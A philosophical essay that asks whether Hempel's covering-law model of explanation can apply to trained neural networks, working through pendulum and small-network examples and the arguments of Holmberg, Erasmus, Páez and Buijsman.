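# Can Trained Neural Networks Be Explained by Covering Laws?

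## What does a covering-law explanation require, and what does a trained network offer?

The covering-law view of scientific explanation holds that we explain an event by showing, from general laws and the circumstances of the case, that people had good reason to expect it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave the view its modern form in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, which has been the starting point for debate about explanation ever since. The strictest version, called deductive-nomological (DN) after the Greek *nomos* (law), requires that the event follow from the laws by deduction.

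An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Programmers choose the network's general layout, but nobody writes down the rule that leads from input to output. Instead, a procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match a set of examples. The results can be very good. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, cite evidence that some medical systems outdo human experts at diagnosis.

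A program that predicts without any stated theory is hard to reconcile with the idea that explaining means deducing from laws. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the DN model can apply to a network's outputs or to the events it predicts.

### The deductive model

A small weight hanging from a one-metre string takes about 2.0 seconds to swing there and back. Why does it take that long, and why will it take the same time tomorrow?

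Physicists answer with a law for pendulums that swing through a small angle:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Here T is the period in seconds, L the length in metres, and g the acceleration of a freely falling body, about 9.81 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface. With L = 1, the square root of 1/9.81 is 0.319, and 2π times that is 2.006. So the law and two facts about this pendulum imply a period of about 2.0 seconds. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, his long restatement of 1965, used the same case, and it fits the general schema that he and Oppenheim had drawn up:

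```
L1, L2, ..., Ln     general laws
C1, C2, ..., Cn     particular facts
-------------------------------------
E                   the event described
```

E is the explanandum, the sentence that describes the event to be explained. The sentences above the line make up the explanans, which explains that event. For the pendulum, L1 is the formula, C1 gives the length of the string, C2 gives the local value of g, and E gives the period.

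Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain a general law, and the deduction must fail without it. The explanans must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it. And the sentences in the explanans must be true.

A covering-law explanation must be a valid deduction, which excludes many everyday explanations. For example, people might say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Hempel and Oppenheim class this as incomplete, since it includes no law and too few of the relevant conditions for anyone to have deduced the accident from it. A deduction can also be valid without explaining anything. "This pendulum is made of brass and takes 2.0 seconds" entails that the pendulum takes 2.0 seconds, but it doesn't explain why. The model therefore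 also requires a law without which the deduction would be invalid.

The condition about empirical content is strictly redundant, because an explanans that entails an observable event already has a testable consequence. The two authors list it anyway because some proposed explanations fail it, such as the "vital force" that some biologists had invoked to explain life. Nobody had a test for the vital force or laws describing how it acted. Gravitational fields are also invisible, but physicists have both tests and laws for them.

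Hempel and Oppenheim required the statements in an explanation to be true, even though nobody can be certain of a law. They considered requiring only strong evidence, but then an account could be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next, when contrary findings came in. They thought it better to conclude that the account had never been correct and had only seemed so. Hempel calls an argument that meets the other conditions, whether or not its statements are true, a "potential explanation"; his example is the discarded phlogiston theory of combustion.

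The schema also applies to regularities. Physicists explain why pendulums in general behave as they do by deriving the pendulum formula from Newton's mechanics. Often such a derivation yields the old law only approximately. Galileo's law makes a falling stone's acceleration constant, whereas Newton's theory implies that it increases very slightly as the stone nears the ground. Hempel still called the result an approximate DN explanation of Galileo's law. But a law can be derived from other laws without being explained. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases, though nobody would accept that as an explanation of them. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they had no criterion to exclude such cases, and restricted their formal definition to particular events.

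### What makes a general statement a law

Some true generalisations cannot serve as the law in a covering-law explanation. If a basket happens to contain only red apples, "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and universal in form, but nobody would use it to explain why an apple from the basket is red. Similarly, every pendulum in a clockmaker's shop might happen to take 2.0 seconds to swing back and forth, but a half-metre pendulum brought into the shop would still take 1.4 seconds.

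That last thought contains the best-known test for a law, which Hempel takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A lawlike statement, meaning one that has every mark of a law except possibly truth, supports claims about cases that have not occurred. We can use the pendulum formula to say that this string, had it been half as long, would have swung in 1.4 seconds, but we can't use the generalisation about the shop to support a claim of that kind. Hempel accepts that passing the test is a sign of a lawlike statement, but he doubts that the test can define one, because what makes a claim about an unrealised case true is at least as puzzling as what makes a statement a law.

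Hempel was firmer in holding that a statement logically equivalent to a finite list of particular facts can never be a law. If someone times three pendulums, A, B and C, and writes "Each of A, B and C has the period that I noted down for it", the sentence is equivalent to three readings joined by "and", and it cannot explain any of them. Hempel wrote that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data concerning particular instances". In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Páez uses this remark to argue against the idea that a trained network could count as a set of laws ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence).

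According to Hempel, a law can meet this requirement with few instances or none. We can derive from Newton's laws how a body would fall near a sphere with the Earth's density and twice its radius, and the derived statement is a law whether or not such a sphere exists. There may only ever be finitely many robins' eggs, but we would need a fact about the world to establish that. The statement about the apples is different because the words "in this basket" already limit it to a finite number.

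A related idea is that laws should not mention particular things. Galileo's law of falling bodies mentions the Earth, however, and Hempel and Oppenheim did not want to lose it. They therefore distinguished fundamental laws from derivative ones. A fundamental law is true, universal, and free of any reference to a particular object, place or time. A derivative law may contain such a reference, provided that it follows from fundamental laws. Their definitions apply, strictly, to a simplified logical language with no means of handling real numbers, so the pendulum formula lies outside it, but the distinction carries over well enough. With g left open the formula names nothing in particular and would be fundamental, in a sense that has nothing to do with rank in physics. Put in the value of g at the Earth's surface and it becomes

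T ≈ 2.006√L, for pendulums at the surface of the Earth,

which is derivative. One can narrow it further, to "whenever a one-metre pendulum swings at the Earth's surface, it takes about 2.0 seconds". Hempel calls a statement of this sort a minimal covering law: it is just broad enough to carry the deduction. He allows it in an explanation, while observing that scientists want laws of much wider scope, under which narrow ones fall as special cases.

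Hempel and Oppenheim found a loophole in their own rule against naming particular things. If "ferple" means "either an apple in this basket now or a sample of ferric oxide", then "everything ferple is red" is universal, covers an unlimited range of things and, at least on the surface, names no object. They responded by allowing only "purely qualitative" terms in fundamental laws, meaning terms that can be defined without pointing to a particular thing, but conceded that they could not make this notion precise. Seventeen years later Hempel still had no fully satisfactory definition of a lawlike statement. The DN model thus rests on a concept that people can apply to clear cases but that nobody in this exchange managed to define. This matters a good deal when the candidate law is as unfamiliar as a table of numbers in a computer.

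### Deductions that do not explain

The four conditions let in too much. Turn the pendulum formula around:

L = gT²/4π²

A period of 2.006 seconds, with g at 9.81, gives a length of 1.00 metre. This deduction is valid and needs the law, and its premises are testable and as true as before. It therefore meets the model's conditions for explaining why the string is a metre long. But the string is a metre long because somebody cut it to that length. Critics call this the asymmetry objection, since we can deduce in both directions but explanation seems to work in only one. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) surveys the debate and gives the more famous version, in which the height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of the shadow. The flagpole's height can be deduced equally well from the shadow's length, but the shadow's length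 does not explain it.

Hempel knew about the problem but was not much troubled by it. He thought people suppose that a pendulum's length explains its period because they can change the length at will and so control the period. But he argued that they can also change the period at will, by changing the length, and that as long as the pendulum stays in one place, neither can change without the other. He concluded that common sense gives no clear reason to call the deduction of period from length an explanation but not the deduction of length from period.

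The reply depends heavily on the pendulum's staying in one place. If it is moved to the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², its period rises to 4.9 seconds while the string remains a metre long, so the period can change without the length changing. But with g fixed, lengthening the string always increases the period, however the string is lengthened. The asymmetry therefore seems to be a fact about which quantity depends on which, and the formula alone does not include that fact.

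Another objection is that the covering-law model requires the explanans to contain enough for the deduction but does not exclude irrelevant premises. Suppose someone casts a spell over a spoonful of table salt and drops the salt into water, where it dissolves. This follows from the premises that all hexed salt dissolves in water and that this salt is hexed. The generalisation is true, the deduction needs it, and it even supports claims about unrealised cases, since any other spoonful would also have dissolved if hexed. But the spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. Valentino and Freitas report a case with the same structure from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A man regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who does so becomes pregnant, so he does not become pregnant.

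Rival accounts deal with both objections by replacing the deductive link with a causal one. In Salmon's causal-mechanical account, as Erasmus and colleagues summarise it, one explains an event by citing the physical processes that led to it and their interactions. For the pendulum these are the pull of gravity on the weight and the tension in the string. The new mechanists, a later group of philosophers, ask for the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, with no steps left out, much as a textbook diagram shows how a cell builds a protein. James Woodward asks instead how the outcome would have differed if the factors cited had been different. The length of the string meets this test, but the spell does not, because the salt would have dissolved without it. None of these accounts requires E to follow from laws, though all of them allow laws to be used. Hempel, however,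 held that causal claims presuppose laws. He said that asserting that a dropped cigarette set fire to a haystack, without being able to state the law or all the conditions, is like holding a note that there is treasure buried somewhere. The asymmetry and irrelevance cases count against the claim that a deduction from laws is sufficient for an explanation, but they leave open whether some law is necessary.

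### When the law is statistical

Many regularities hold only for the most part. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, accordingly set an inductive form of explanation beside the deductive one, and he called it inductive-statistical, or IS. Its simplest schema is:

```
p(G | F) = r, with r close to 1     statistical law
a is F                              particular fact
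=====================================  [r]
a is G
```

The double line means that the premises make the conclusion highly probable without guaranteeing it, and r measures how strongly they support it. Suppose 95 per cent of stopwatch readings for one-metre pendulums fall between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. If a particular reading comes from a one-metre pendulum, one should expect it, with probability 0.95, to fall in that range. If it does, the statistical law and the fact about the pendulum's length explain why.

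Because r must be close to 1, a factor does not explain an outcome merely by making it more probable. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate the model with a patient who has breast cancer. They say a mutation in the gene BRCA1 explains the cancer because it makes the disease more probable. The example meets Hempel's standard only if the mutation makes cancer very likely. Hempel applied this standard to a case raised by the philosopher Michael Scriven. Only people with syphilis develop the disease paresis, and few of them do. Scriven thought that the earlier infection explains a patient's paresis. Hempel answered that syphilis no more explains paresis than buying a ticket explains winning the Irish sweepstakes, although only ticket-holders win.

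Adding true premises can also undermine an IS explanation, whereas a DN explanation is a valid deduction and stays valid whatever is added. In the stopwatch case, if we add that this observer has slow reactions and that only 10 per cent of her readings fall in the range, we no longer have reason to expect her reading to fall there. Hempel therefore required the statistical law to take account of everything known that would change the probability. This makes an IS explanation relative to a state of knowledge, unlike a DN explanation. Both kinds are called covering-law explanations.

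### A network fitted to pendulums

In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event or the premises come first. In 1965 Hempel still thought that every adequate explanation of an event could have served to predict it, had someone had the premises in time. But he now left open whether every good prediction could serve as an explanation, and some clearly could not. For example, a run of experiments may give excellent grounds for expecting a metal's electrical resistance to rise with temperature without showing why it does. On his view, an explanation requires general principles that a prediction can do without.

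Neural networks make predictions of that sort on a large scale. Imagine a student who has never heard of the pendulum formula. She measures 500 pendulums between 0.1 and 2 metres long, all in one laboratory, and records a length and a period for each. She then sets up a very small network with a single input, the length, and a single output, the predicted period. Between them stand ten units. Each unit multiplies the length by one number, adds another, and passes the result on if it is positive; if it is negative the unit passes on zero. The output multiplies what arrives from each unit by a further number, adds everything up, and adds one last number. In symbols:

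predicted T = b + v1·max(0, w1L + c1) + ... + v10·max(0, w10L + c10)

The network has thirty-one adjustable numbers in total, called its weights. (Engineers often use "weights" only for the multipliers and call the added numbers "biases".) Once the weights are set, they and the network's layout, or architecture, determine one output for every input, so the network is a mathematical function.

Training sets the weights. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) describes the general procedure, which applies directly here. The student keeps back 100 of her pairs as a test set and starts with random weights, so the first outputs are nonsense. For a pendulum whose measured period is 2.0 seconds, the network might predict 0.4, giving an error of 1.6 and a squared error of 2.56. The average of the squared errors over the other 400 pairs is the loss, which measures how badly the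 current weights do. The computer works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the thirty-one weights would lower the loss, shifts them all a little in the favourable direction, and repeats this thousands of times. If the predictions are also close on the 100 test pairs, which were not used to adjust the weights, the network is said to generalise well.

The test pairs come from the same population as the training pairs, namely pendulums in this laboratory within this range of lengths. That population is the training distribution, and a good test result is direct evidence only about it.

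Suppose the training succeeds. The student enters 1.00 metre, a length that does not appear in her data, and the network returns 2.0 seconds. Nobody gave it the formula or g, and nobody inspecting its weights would find a square root or the number π. Each unit contributes a straight line with one bend, so the network's function is a chain of at most eleven straight segments close to the curve T ≈ 2.006√L. Gravity never varied in the laboratory, so nothing in the data separates its contribution from the constant 2π. Networks in practical use differ from this one mainly in scale. They have many layers of units and take many inputs, so the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. This is a large part of why Páez finds their workings so hard to relate to the features of the input.

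If someone asks why the one-metre pendulum takes 2.0 seconds, a physicist can write out the explanans, while the student can offer the same figure and the network's thirty-one numbers. Two things might need explaining: the pendulum's period, and the network's output of 2.0 when the student entered 1.00. The weights and the rules of arithmetic look like promising premises for explaining the output, if numbers fitted to 400 readings can count as a law and not as one of Hempel's telescoped summaries. The prospects for explaining the period look poorer. The student has no explicit theory, meaning a set of general statements about pendulums from which she could deduce consequences, and on one view that lack alone prevents a network from grounding an explanation. Can the weights, or anything that people can find in them, serve as the laws L1 to Ln in the schema?

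## Why might a network without an explicit theory be unable to ground an explanation?

In *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022), Lars Holmberg, a computer scientist at Malmö University, argued that a network without a theory cannot yield a scientific explanation. He was writing about the image classifiers of the time, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories such as "tiger" or "cowboy hat". He asked ten people to judge tools that highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's answer, and he used the DN model to work out what to expect from such tools.

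Holmberg begins with David Hume's problem of induction. People expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, but no scientific argument can justify that expectation. He concludes that a scientific explanation needs a falsifiable theory, one from which people can deduce predictions that would refute it if they failed. He uses falsifiability, an idea best known from the philosopher Karl Popper, to separate science from pseudoscience.

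He then argues that neural networks have no such theory behind them. In other kinds of machine learning, a theory guides the programmer's choice of algorithm. Someone who already believed that a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length could have the computer fit only the multiplier *a* in T = a√L. The shape of the curve would then come from theory, and only the value of *a* from the data. The student's network gets the shape from the data as well. Holmberg cites the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with enough units can approximate practically any continuous function as closely as one likes. The choice of a network therefore determines very little about the function, and the rest depends on the training data and their labels (the correct answers that come with the examples).

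In numbered steps, the argument is as follows:

1. A scientific explanation deduces its explanandum from a falsifiable theory.
2. Training forms a neural network inductively, from data and labels.
3. Whatever arises in that way contains no falsifiable theory, and no model that such a theory justifies.
4. So a trained network contains no theory or model in the DN sense.
5. So a trained network cannot yield a scientifically valid explanation.

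Holmberg does not state step 3. He goes from step 2 to step 4 with the word "consequently", but that inference is valid only with a premise like step 3.

### Theories, models, kinds, entities and data

The "model in the DN sense" of step 4 differs from the "trained model" that engineers talk about. Holmberg took this DN notion of a model from the philosopher James Overton. For *Explanation in Science* (2012), Overton collected 781 articles from one year of the journal *Science* and studied samples of their sentences to see what scientists explain and what they use to explain it. He sorted both into five categories.

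One of Overton's examples concerns HIP 13044, a star late in its life. Astronomers had found unexplained signals of 1.4 and 3.5 days in its brightness and suggested that high-order oscillations of the star might be causing them. The brightness measurements are data. HIP 13044 is an entity, a particular thing in the world, and it belongs to the kind *star*. A model is an abstract description of how the qualities of a kind depend on one another, such as how a star's oscillations affect its brightness. A theory consists of principles that scientists use to build and justify models, in this case the principles of stellar dynamics. Overton classifies an explanation by the category of what explains and the category of what is explained. Here a theory explains data, and he puts DN explanations in the same class.

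Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, apply the scheme to neural networks and find only kinds, entities and data in them. With only these, the student would have her readings, the particular pendulums she measured and the kind *pendulum*, but no theory or model.

She may have a model, since her network's function relates a pendulum's length to its period, which is close to what Overton means by an abstract description of a kind. Holmberg and his co-authors exclude it because no theory justifies it, but Overton does not require every explanation to rest on a theory. In a random sample of 25 sentences containing "explain", "explains" or "explained", he counted two explanations that went from theory to data and nine that went from a model to a kind. If he is right about how scientists explain things, step 1 describes a rare form of explanation,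 so a network could fall short of it and still resemble many of the explanations published in *Science*.

### The review of nine papers

Holmberg and colleagues also reviewed research that tries to connect the insides of neural networks with concepts that people understand. They searched four databases for papers from 2018 to September 2021 and kept nine. They sorted these by Overton's categories and by three kinds of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes. "What if I see?" asks what to expect, given an observation. "What if I do?" asks what would follow from a change that somebody makes. "What if I had done?" asks how a past case would have turned out under a different choice. Some papers appear in more than one cell of the resulting table:

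| Question | Model to data | Kind to data |
|---|---|---|
| What if I see? | Evidence that network and human experts decide alike; concepts necessary or sufficient for a decision | Images typical of a concept |
| What if I do? | Decision trees and logical rules that imitate the network | Typical and atypical images; decisions related to a preset list of concepts |
| What if I had done? | None | Health records used to compare a past treatment with an alternative |

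None of the nine papers used a theory to explain data, and none dealt with the relation between data and individual entities, such as telling one zebra from another. Of the two that came closest to a theory, one built a decision tree to answer questions such as why a network had labelled a picture a coast and not a mountain, and the other produced logical rules about where the eyes, nose and mouth lie in a face. Holmberg and colleagues allow that one could see an implicit theory in the assumption that a tree or a set of rules can explain a network's decision.

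The count of zero is weak evidence for the general argument. The search required the word "understandable" to occur within three words of "concept", which favours papers about concepts over papers about theories. It returned only 13 relevant papers, of which nine were kept. A count of what a small group of researchers had attempted by 2021 cannot show that nobody could deduce anything from a theory in or about a network.

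### A law under scrutiny

In the same review, Holmberg and colleagues equate the trained network with a law in the DN sense, and later call it "a law under scrutiny". This is hard to reconcile with Holmberg's 2022 statement that a trained network is "not based on any theory or law in a DN-sense". If the network is a law, one can state the input, apply the law and deduce the output. Hempel and Oppenheim required a general law among the premises, but not a theory behind that law.

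Under Holmberg's stricter condition, the law must itself follow from a model that a theory supports. One could accept that a network is a law and still say it fails this condition. But the condition would also exclude deductions from fundamental laws, which do not follow from anything deeper, so it is not part of the DN model as Hempel and Oppenheim set it out.

The phrase "under scrutiny" suggests a better way to reconcile the two papers. A law under scrutiny is a candidate that nobody has yet shown to be true, and a deduction from it would be one of Hempel's potential explanations. On this reading, the conclusion that a network *cannot* yield a scientific explanation means only that nobody has shown that it does. Holmberg and his co-authors do not say this, and they may have worded the point loosely. Their reading also leaves open whether a function made up of fitted numbers can be lawlike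 at all, which Páez denies.

### Does inductive training rule out a theory?

Scientists find laws inductively too. Kepler worked out Mars's elliptical orbit from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, nearly eighty years before Newton published a theory that implied elliptical orbits. Similarly, if the student plotted her 400 readings, noticed the square root and wrote down T ≈ 2.006√L, the formula would come entirely from data. It would also be the derivative law that physicists obtain from Newton's mechanics.

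How a general statement came about does not settle whether it is a law, so step 3 is false as it stands. Philosophers separate how people come upon an idea (the context of discovery) from their reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* treats whether networks help people understand the world as a question of justification. Laws do not avoid Hume's problem either. A physicist who deduces tomorrow's period from the pendulum formula still relies on past observations for her confidence that the formula will hold.

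Step 2 describes an image classifier of 2022 well, since its training examples are labelled photographs. It fits a network trained on text less well, because the training data can include physics textbooks, which contain explicit theories.

A trained network makes predictions that can fail, contrary to Step 3's further implication that nothing in it is falsifiable. The student trained her network on pendulums up to two metres long. Suppose that beyond that length its output continues in a straight line, with the slope the true curve has at two metres. It would then predict a period of about 8.5 seconds for a ten-metre pendulum, whereas the formula gives 6.3. One measurement would show which is wrong. Holmberg himself recommends the highlighting tools to people who want to falsify a trained network, which makes sense only if a network can be wrong.

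He could reply that the student never claimed anything about ten-metre pendulums. A failure outside the training distribution refutes little until someone specifies which cases the network is meant to cover. ResNet50, the classifier in Holmberg's study, labelled a horse a Great Dane because its thousand categories did not include horses. One can call this either a mistake by the classifier or a misuse of it. Holmberg stresses that a network cannot identify the limits of its domain without human help.

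A theory does have an advantage here, because we can use it to deduce where a formula will fail. The pendulum formula holds only for small swings, though nothing in the formula shows this. Newton's mechanics implies that it will fail for wide swings, and by how much. A pendulum that swings out to the horizontal on each side takes about 18 per cent longer than the formula predicts. The student has no comparable way to deduce where her network will fail, so she has to test it.

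When a network fails inside its intended range, whether the failure refutes a claim about it depends on how strong the claim is. A single mislabelled photograph refutes the claim that the network always gives the right label. The claim that it does so in 95 per cent of cases is compatible with many errors, though a long enough run of them would count heavily against it. Explanations based on this second kind of claim would be IS explanations, which Holmberg and colleagues explicitly exclude from their analysis, so their argument does not address the statistical half of the covering-law model.

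### Explaining the forecast and explaining the weather

To illustrate his question, Holmberg asks why a network classified a photograph of a tiger as a tiger. This question is about the network, whereas a theory missing from the training would be about tigers. We can deduce the label without such a theory, using the weights, the architecture, the numbers that encode the photograph and the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, Holmberg and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often left unclear whether the aim was to understand the trained network or the part of the world it deals with. One of those papers could explain that a network classified a scene as a bedroom and not a stable because it had detected a person and a bed. Holmberg and colleagues point out that such an explanation concerns how the network associates inputs with outputs and need not hold in the world.

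The two aims are easier to tell apart in weather forecasting than when both concern a photograph of a tiger. Beisbart describes networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to predict four quantities, including the air temperature two metres above the ground, on a grid covering the globe. The networks received the same quantities at two earlier times and some information about terrain and sunlight. The researchers used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather to build them, yet the combined forecasts of 32 networks were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have done better than conventional models.

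Such a network might predict that it will be 12 degrees in Bern tomorrow afternoon. Someone could ask why the network gave that figure, or why Bern will have that temperature. If the temperature turns out to be 5 degrees, the first question still has the same answer, but the second has none, because nobody can explain an event that did not happen.

Programmers build conventional weather simulations on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. These equations help explain why the computer produced its forecast. Because they describe air at least approximately, they also help explain the weather itself, so the two explanations share some premises. Weyn's group did not build any such equations into its networks, so the weights can explain the forecast without explaining the temperature in Bern.

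Holmberg's argument is thus about the second explanandum. The lack of a theory of the weather is a reason to doubt that a network can explain the weather, and it has no bearing on whether anyone can explain the network's output. Even about the weather, the argument claims too much. Beisbart shows this by turning a network's prediction into a deduction, which in slightly simplified form is:

```
At an earlier time, quantities X had the values x.
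Later quantities Y depend on X as the network's function f specifies.
---------------------------------------------------------------------
At the later time, quantities Y have the values y.
```

The second premise is a general claim about the atmosphere that a bad enough forecast would falsify, but it is not a known law of nature. It might break down into assumptions that include one, but someone who knows only how to train and run the network cannot tell. Beisbart concludes that such a person cannot know whether the network contains an explanation, whereas Holmberg concludes that the network does not contain one. Showing that Holmberg is right would require looking inside the network and knowing what a theory would look like there.

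Even if the second premise were a law, the deduction might contain much that is irrelevant. Someone who wants to know why there was a thunderstorm receives a long list of temperatures and other quantities, only some of which belong to the pattern that makes up the storm. Beisbart compares this with the objection that the DN model allows irrelevant premises, which the hexed salt example illustrates.

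People often manage without an explanation of the second kind. Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and argues that people should likewise judge a network by how well it performs. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that those doctors could still say they chose aspirin because it had worked for similar patients and, ideally, because trials had confirmed this. These reasons explained the prescription but not how the drug worked. Buijsman thinks that a diagnostic network should be compared with the doctor, not the drug, since people use it to make or support decisions. If so, a patient most needs an explanation of the network's output, and that can be given without a theory of the disease.

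## Can a network's weights play the part of laws?

Erasmus and colleagues think a network's weights can play the part of laws. They argue that the DN model applies to a neural network as it would to any natural phenomenon, and that the inductive-statistical, causal-mechanical and new mechanist accounts do too. Their main example is a program that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained to judge breast density from mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The program is a ResNet-18, a widely used image-classification design with 18 layers of units.

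The researchers used 41,479 of their 58,894 mammograms for training and 8,977 for testing. The program puts each image into one of four categories, from fatty to dense. On the test images it agreed with experts 77 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent when the only choice was between dense and non-dense. In clinical use the figures were 90 and 94 per cent.

Suppose the program classifies a patient's mammogram as dense. To explain this, Erasmus and colleagues would list the numbers that encode the image, the architecture, and every weight in every layer. Anyone with enough patience could then use these to calculate a score for each category. A final rule assigns the image to the most probable category, and the classification follows. Erasmus and colleagues treat this rule and the statements of how the weights produce the output as the law-like premises, and the numbers for the image as the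 particular facts. They also include "the output value c" in the information about the image. If c is the classification, it has to be removed from the premises, because otherwise they would already state the result and the laws would not be needed to derive it.

A ResNet-18 has roughly eleven million weights, so nobody could take in an explanation that uses them as laws. Erasmus and colleagues don't think this disqualifies it as an explanation. They argue that making an explanation more complex never makes the phenomenon less explainable, though it may make the explanation harder to understand.

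In a DN explanation, an event follows from a law and some facts. It still follows if we replace the law with several more detailed laws that jointly entail that law. For instance, we might explain why a steel bearing moves across a table by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals and that somebody has brought a magnet close. Adding the distance, the friction and the laws of motion makes the explanation longer and harder to follow, but the deduction is still valid. Understanding depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between a network's accuracy and its explainability is really between accuracy and how easily people can understand it.

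The thesis is hard to deny for deductions, but it preserves an explanation only if there was one to begin with. Someone who doubts that a list of weights contains a law will not be persuaded by the claim that a longer list would be just as good. The thesis looks wrong for statistical explanations, at least by Hempel's standard. Erasmus and colleagues grant that a new fact can lower the probability of the outcome, and say that this makes the explanation less successful. Hempel would say that no IS explanation is left, as with the slow observer and her stopwatch.

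### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with two inputs, a and b, and two units between input and output shows what the deduction looks like in full:

```
L1  For all inputs a and b, h1 = max(0, 2a − b).
L2  For all inputs a and b, h2 = max(0, b − 1).
L3  For all inputs, score = h1 − 3·h2 + 0.5.
L4  The output is "yes" if the score is above 0, otherwise "no".
C1  On this occasion a = 1.
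C2  On this occasion b = 1.
----------------------------------------------------------------
E   On this occasion the output is "yes".
```

With both inputs at 1, h1 = max(0, 1) = 1 and h2 = max(0, 0) = 0. The score is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is above 0, so the output is "yes". The L lines are general. The C lines are particular, and alone they imply nothing about the output. The L lines also support claims about inputs that nobody entered. If b had been 2, h1 would have been 0, h2 would have been 1, and the score would have been −2.5, so the output would have been "no".

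We could instead count the network's nine weights as particular facts. They are 2, −1 and 0 for the first unit, 0, 1 and −1 for the second, and 1, −3 and 0.5 for the output. The law would then be a rule for how to multiply, add and discard negative values in any network with this layout, whatever its weights. We had the same choice with g in the pendulum formula.

### Páez's objections

Páez begins by asking what the laws would connect. He argues that they can't connect kinds of input with kinds of output, because no class of inputs produces the correct decision every time. He says they can't connect features with decisions either. A bank may train a network on applicants' income, age and credit history, but choosing those features doesn't guarantee any particular prediction.

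He is right about both, and the 77 per cent agreement with experts shows that "every mammogram of dense tissue is classified as dense" is not a law. But the deduction doesn't use laws of that kind. L1 to L4 relate numbers to numbers, and they explain wrong answers as well as right ones. If two banks train networks on the same features and get different predictions, each prediction still follows from the weights of the network that produced it. Some classes of input also always get the same output. In the two-unit network, h1 is never negative, and h2 is 0 whenever b is 1 or less, so for any such input the score is at least 0.5 and the network returns "yes".

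Páez then considers the weights themselves, which he calls the only viable alternative. He objects that nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the input, because the inputs interact. They interact even in the small network. When b is 2, raising a from 0 to 1 leaves h1 at 0, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds 2 to both h1 and the score. Anyone can deduce both results. Nobody could keep track of millions of weights, but the deduction would still be valid even though the explanation would be hard to understand. Erasmus and colleagues wanted to draw this distinction between validity and understanding.

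Páez's more serious objection is about the form of the premises. He says that a description of a trained model is a conjunction of singular sentences about its weights, and is therefore one of Hempel's telescoped summaries. "The first weight is 2" is a singular sentence, but L1 covers every pair of inputs, including pairs that nobody will ever enter, whereas the list of three timed pendulums covered only those three. Páez himself notes earlier in the same chapter that models admit infinitely many input-output pairs, and adds that "their abstract nature makes them akin to a law of nature".

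"Infinitely many" is not quite true of a model on a computer. If a and b are 16-bit numbers, there are at most about 4.3 billion pairs, and in principle we could replace L1 to L4 with a table. The machine limits the pairs much as the words "in this basket" limit the apples. The function is probably still not a telescoped summary, because each line of the table would be general. "If someone enters 1 and 1, the output is 'yes'" applies to every occasion on which anybody enters those numbers.

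Páez also objects that a trained model is a custom-made device whose features may correspond to nothing outside its own data, though he makes a partial exception for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Hempel was more permissive about narrow laws, since he kept Galileo's law and accepted minimal covering laws. We get L1 to L4 by putting nine numbers into a general rule for networks of this layout, much as we get T ≈ 2.006√L by putting a value of g into the pendulum formula. The weights therefore play the same role as g, which isn't a law but helps turn a general formula into a narrower one for the case in hand. We learn nothing about other networks from this result, and philosophers dispute whether any wider laws unify different networks.

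The last objection is that nobody can know whether the explanans is true. Páez bases this on what machine-learning textbooks call identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights, and deep networks are not identifiable. In the two-unit network, we can double the weights into the first unit, so that h1 = max(0, 4a − 2b), and halve the number by which the output multiplies h1 without changing any score. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs could never tell which version was running. Páez concludes that we can't say which of many equivalent models generated an output, and so can't give a true explanation of it.

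But identifiability concerns what we can infer from data, and the weights can be read directly from a file. The company that trained the network can read them, and so can anyone else if the company has published them, as many do. When only the company has the file, outsiders lack the explanation, much as a patient may lack an explanation that is in her doctor's notes.

If two settings are equivalent, the output is the same whichever one is in the file. The outsider's problem is more serious with networks that are only about equally accurate, since these can disagree about a particular mammogram. Even then, Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises to be true and did not require anyone to be certain of them. It therefore doesn't follow, as Páez infers, that premises nobody can verify cannot meet the truth condition.

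### Mathematics or causes?

L1 to L4 look more like arithmetic than like physics, and Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that we should regard them this way. On this view, a trained network is a mathematical function, and also a piece of software that many computers can run but that is not identical to any of them. This makes it an abstract object, which cannot cause anything. Erasmus and colleagues had described the signals between a network's units as causal interactions. Páez calls this an analogy. Buijsman accepts that there are causes on the chip but thinks that people who ask for an explanation of a network usually want to know about the function.

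On his view, only counterfactual dependence remains, meaning that the output would have been different if the input, the weights or the training data had been different. This is easy to check for inputs, since we only have to run the function on another pair of numbers.

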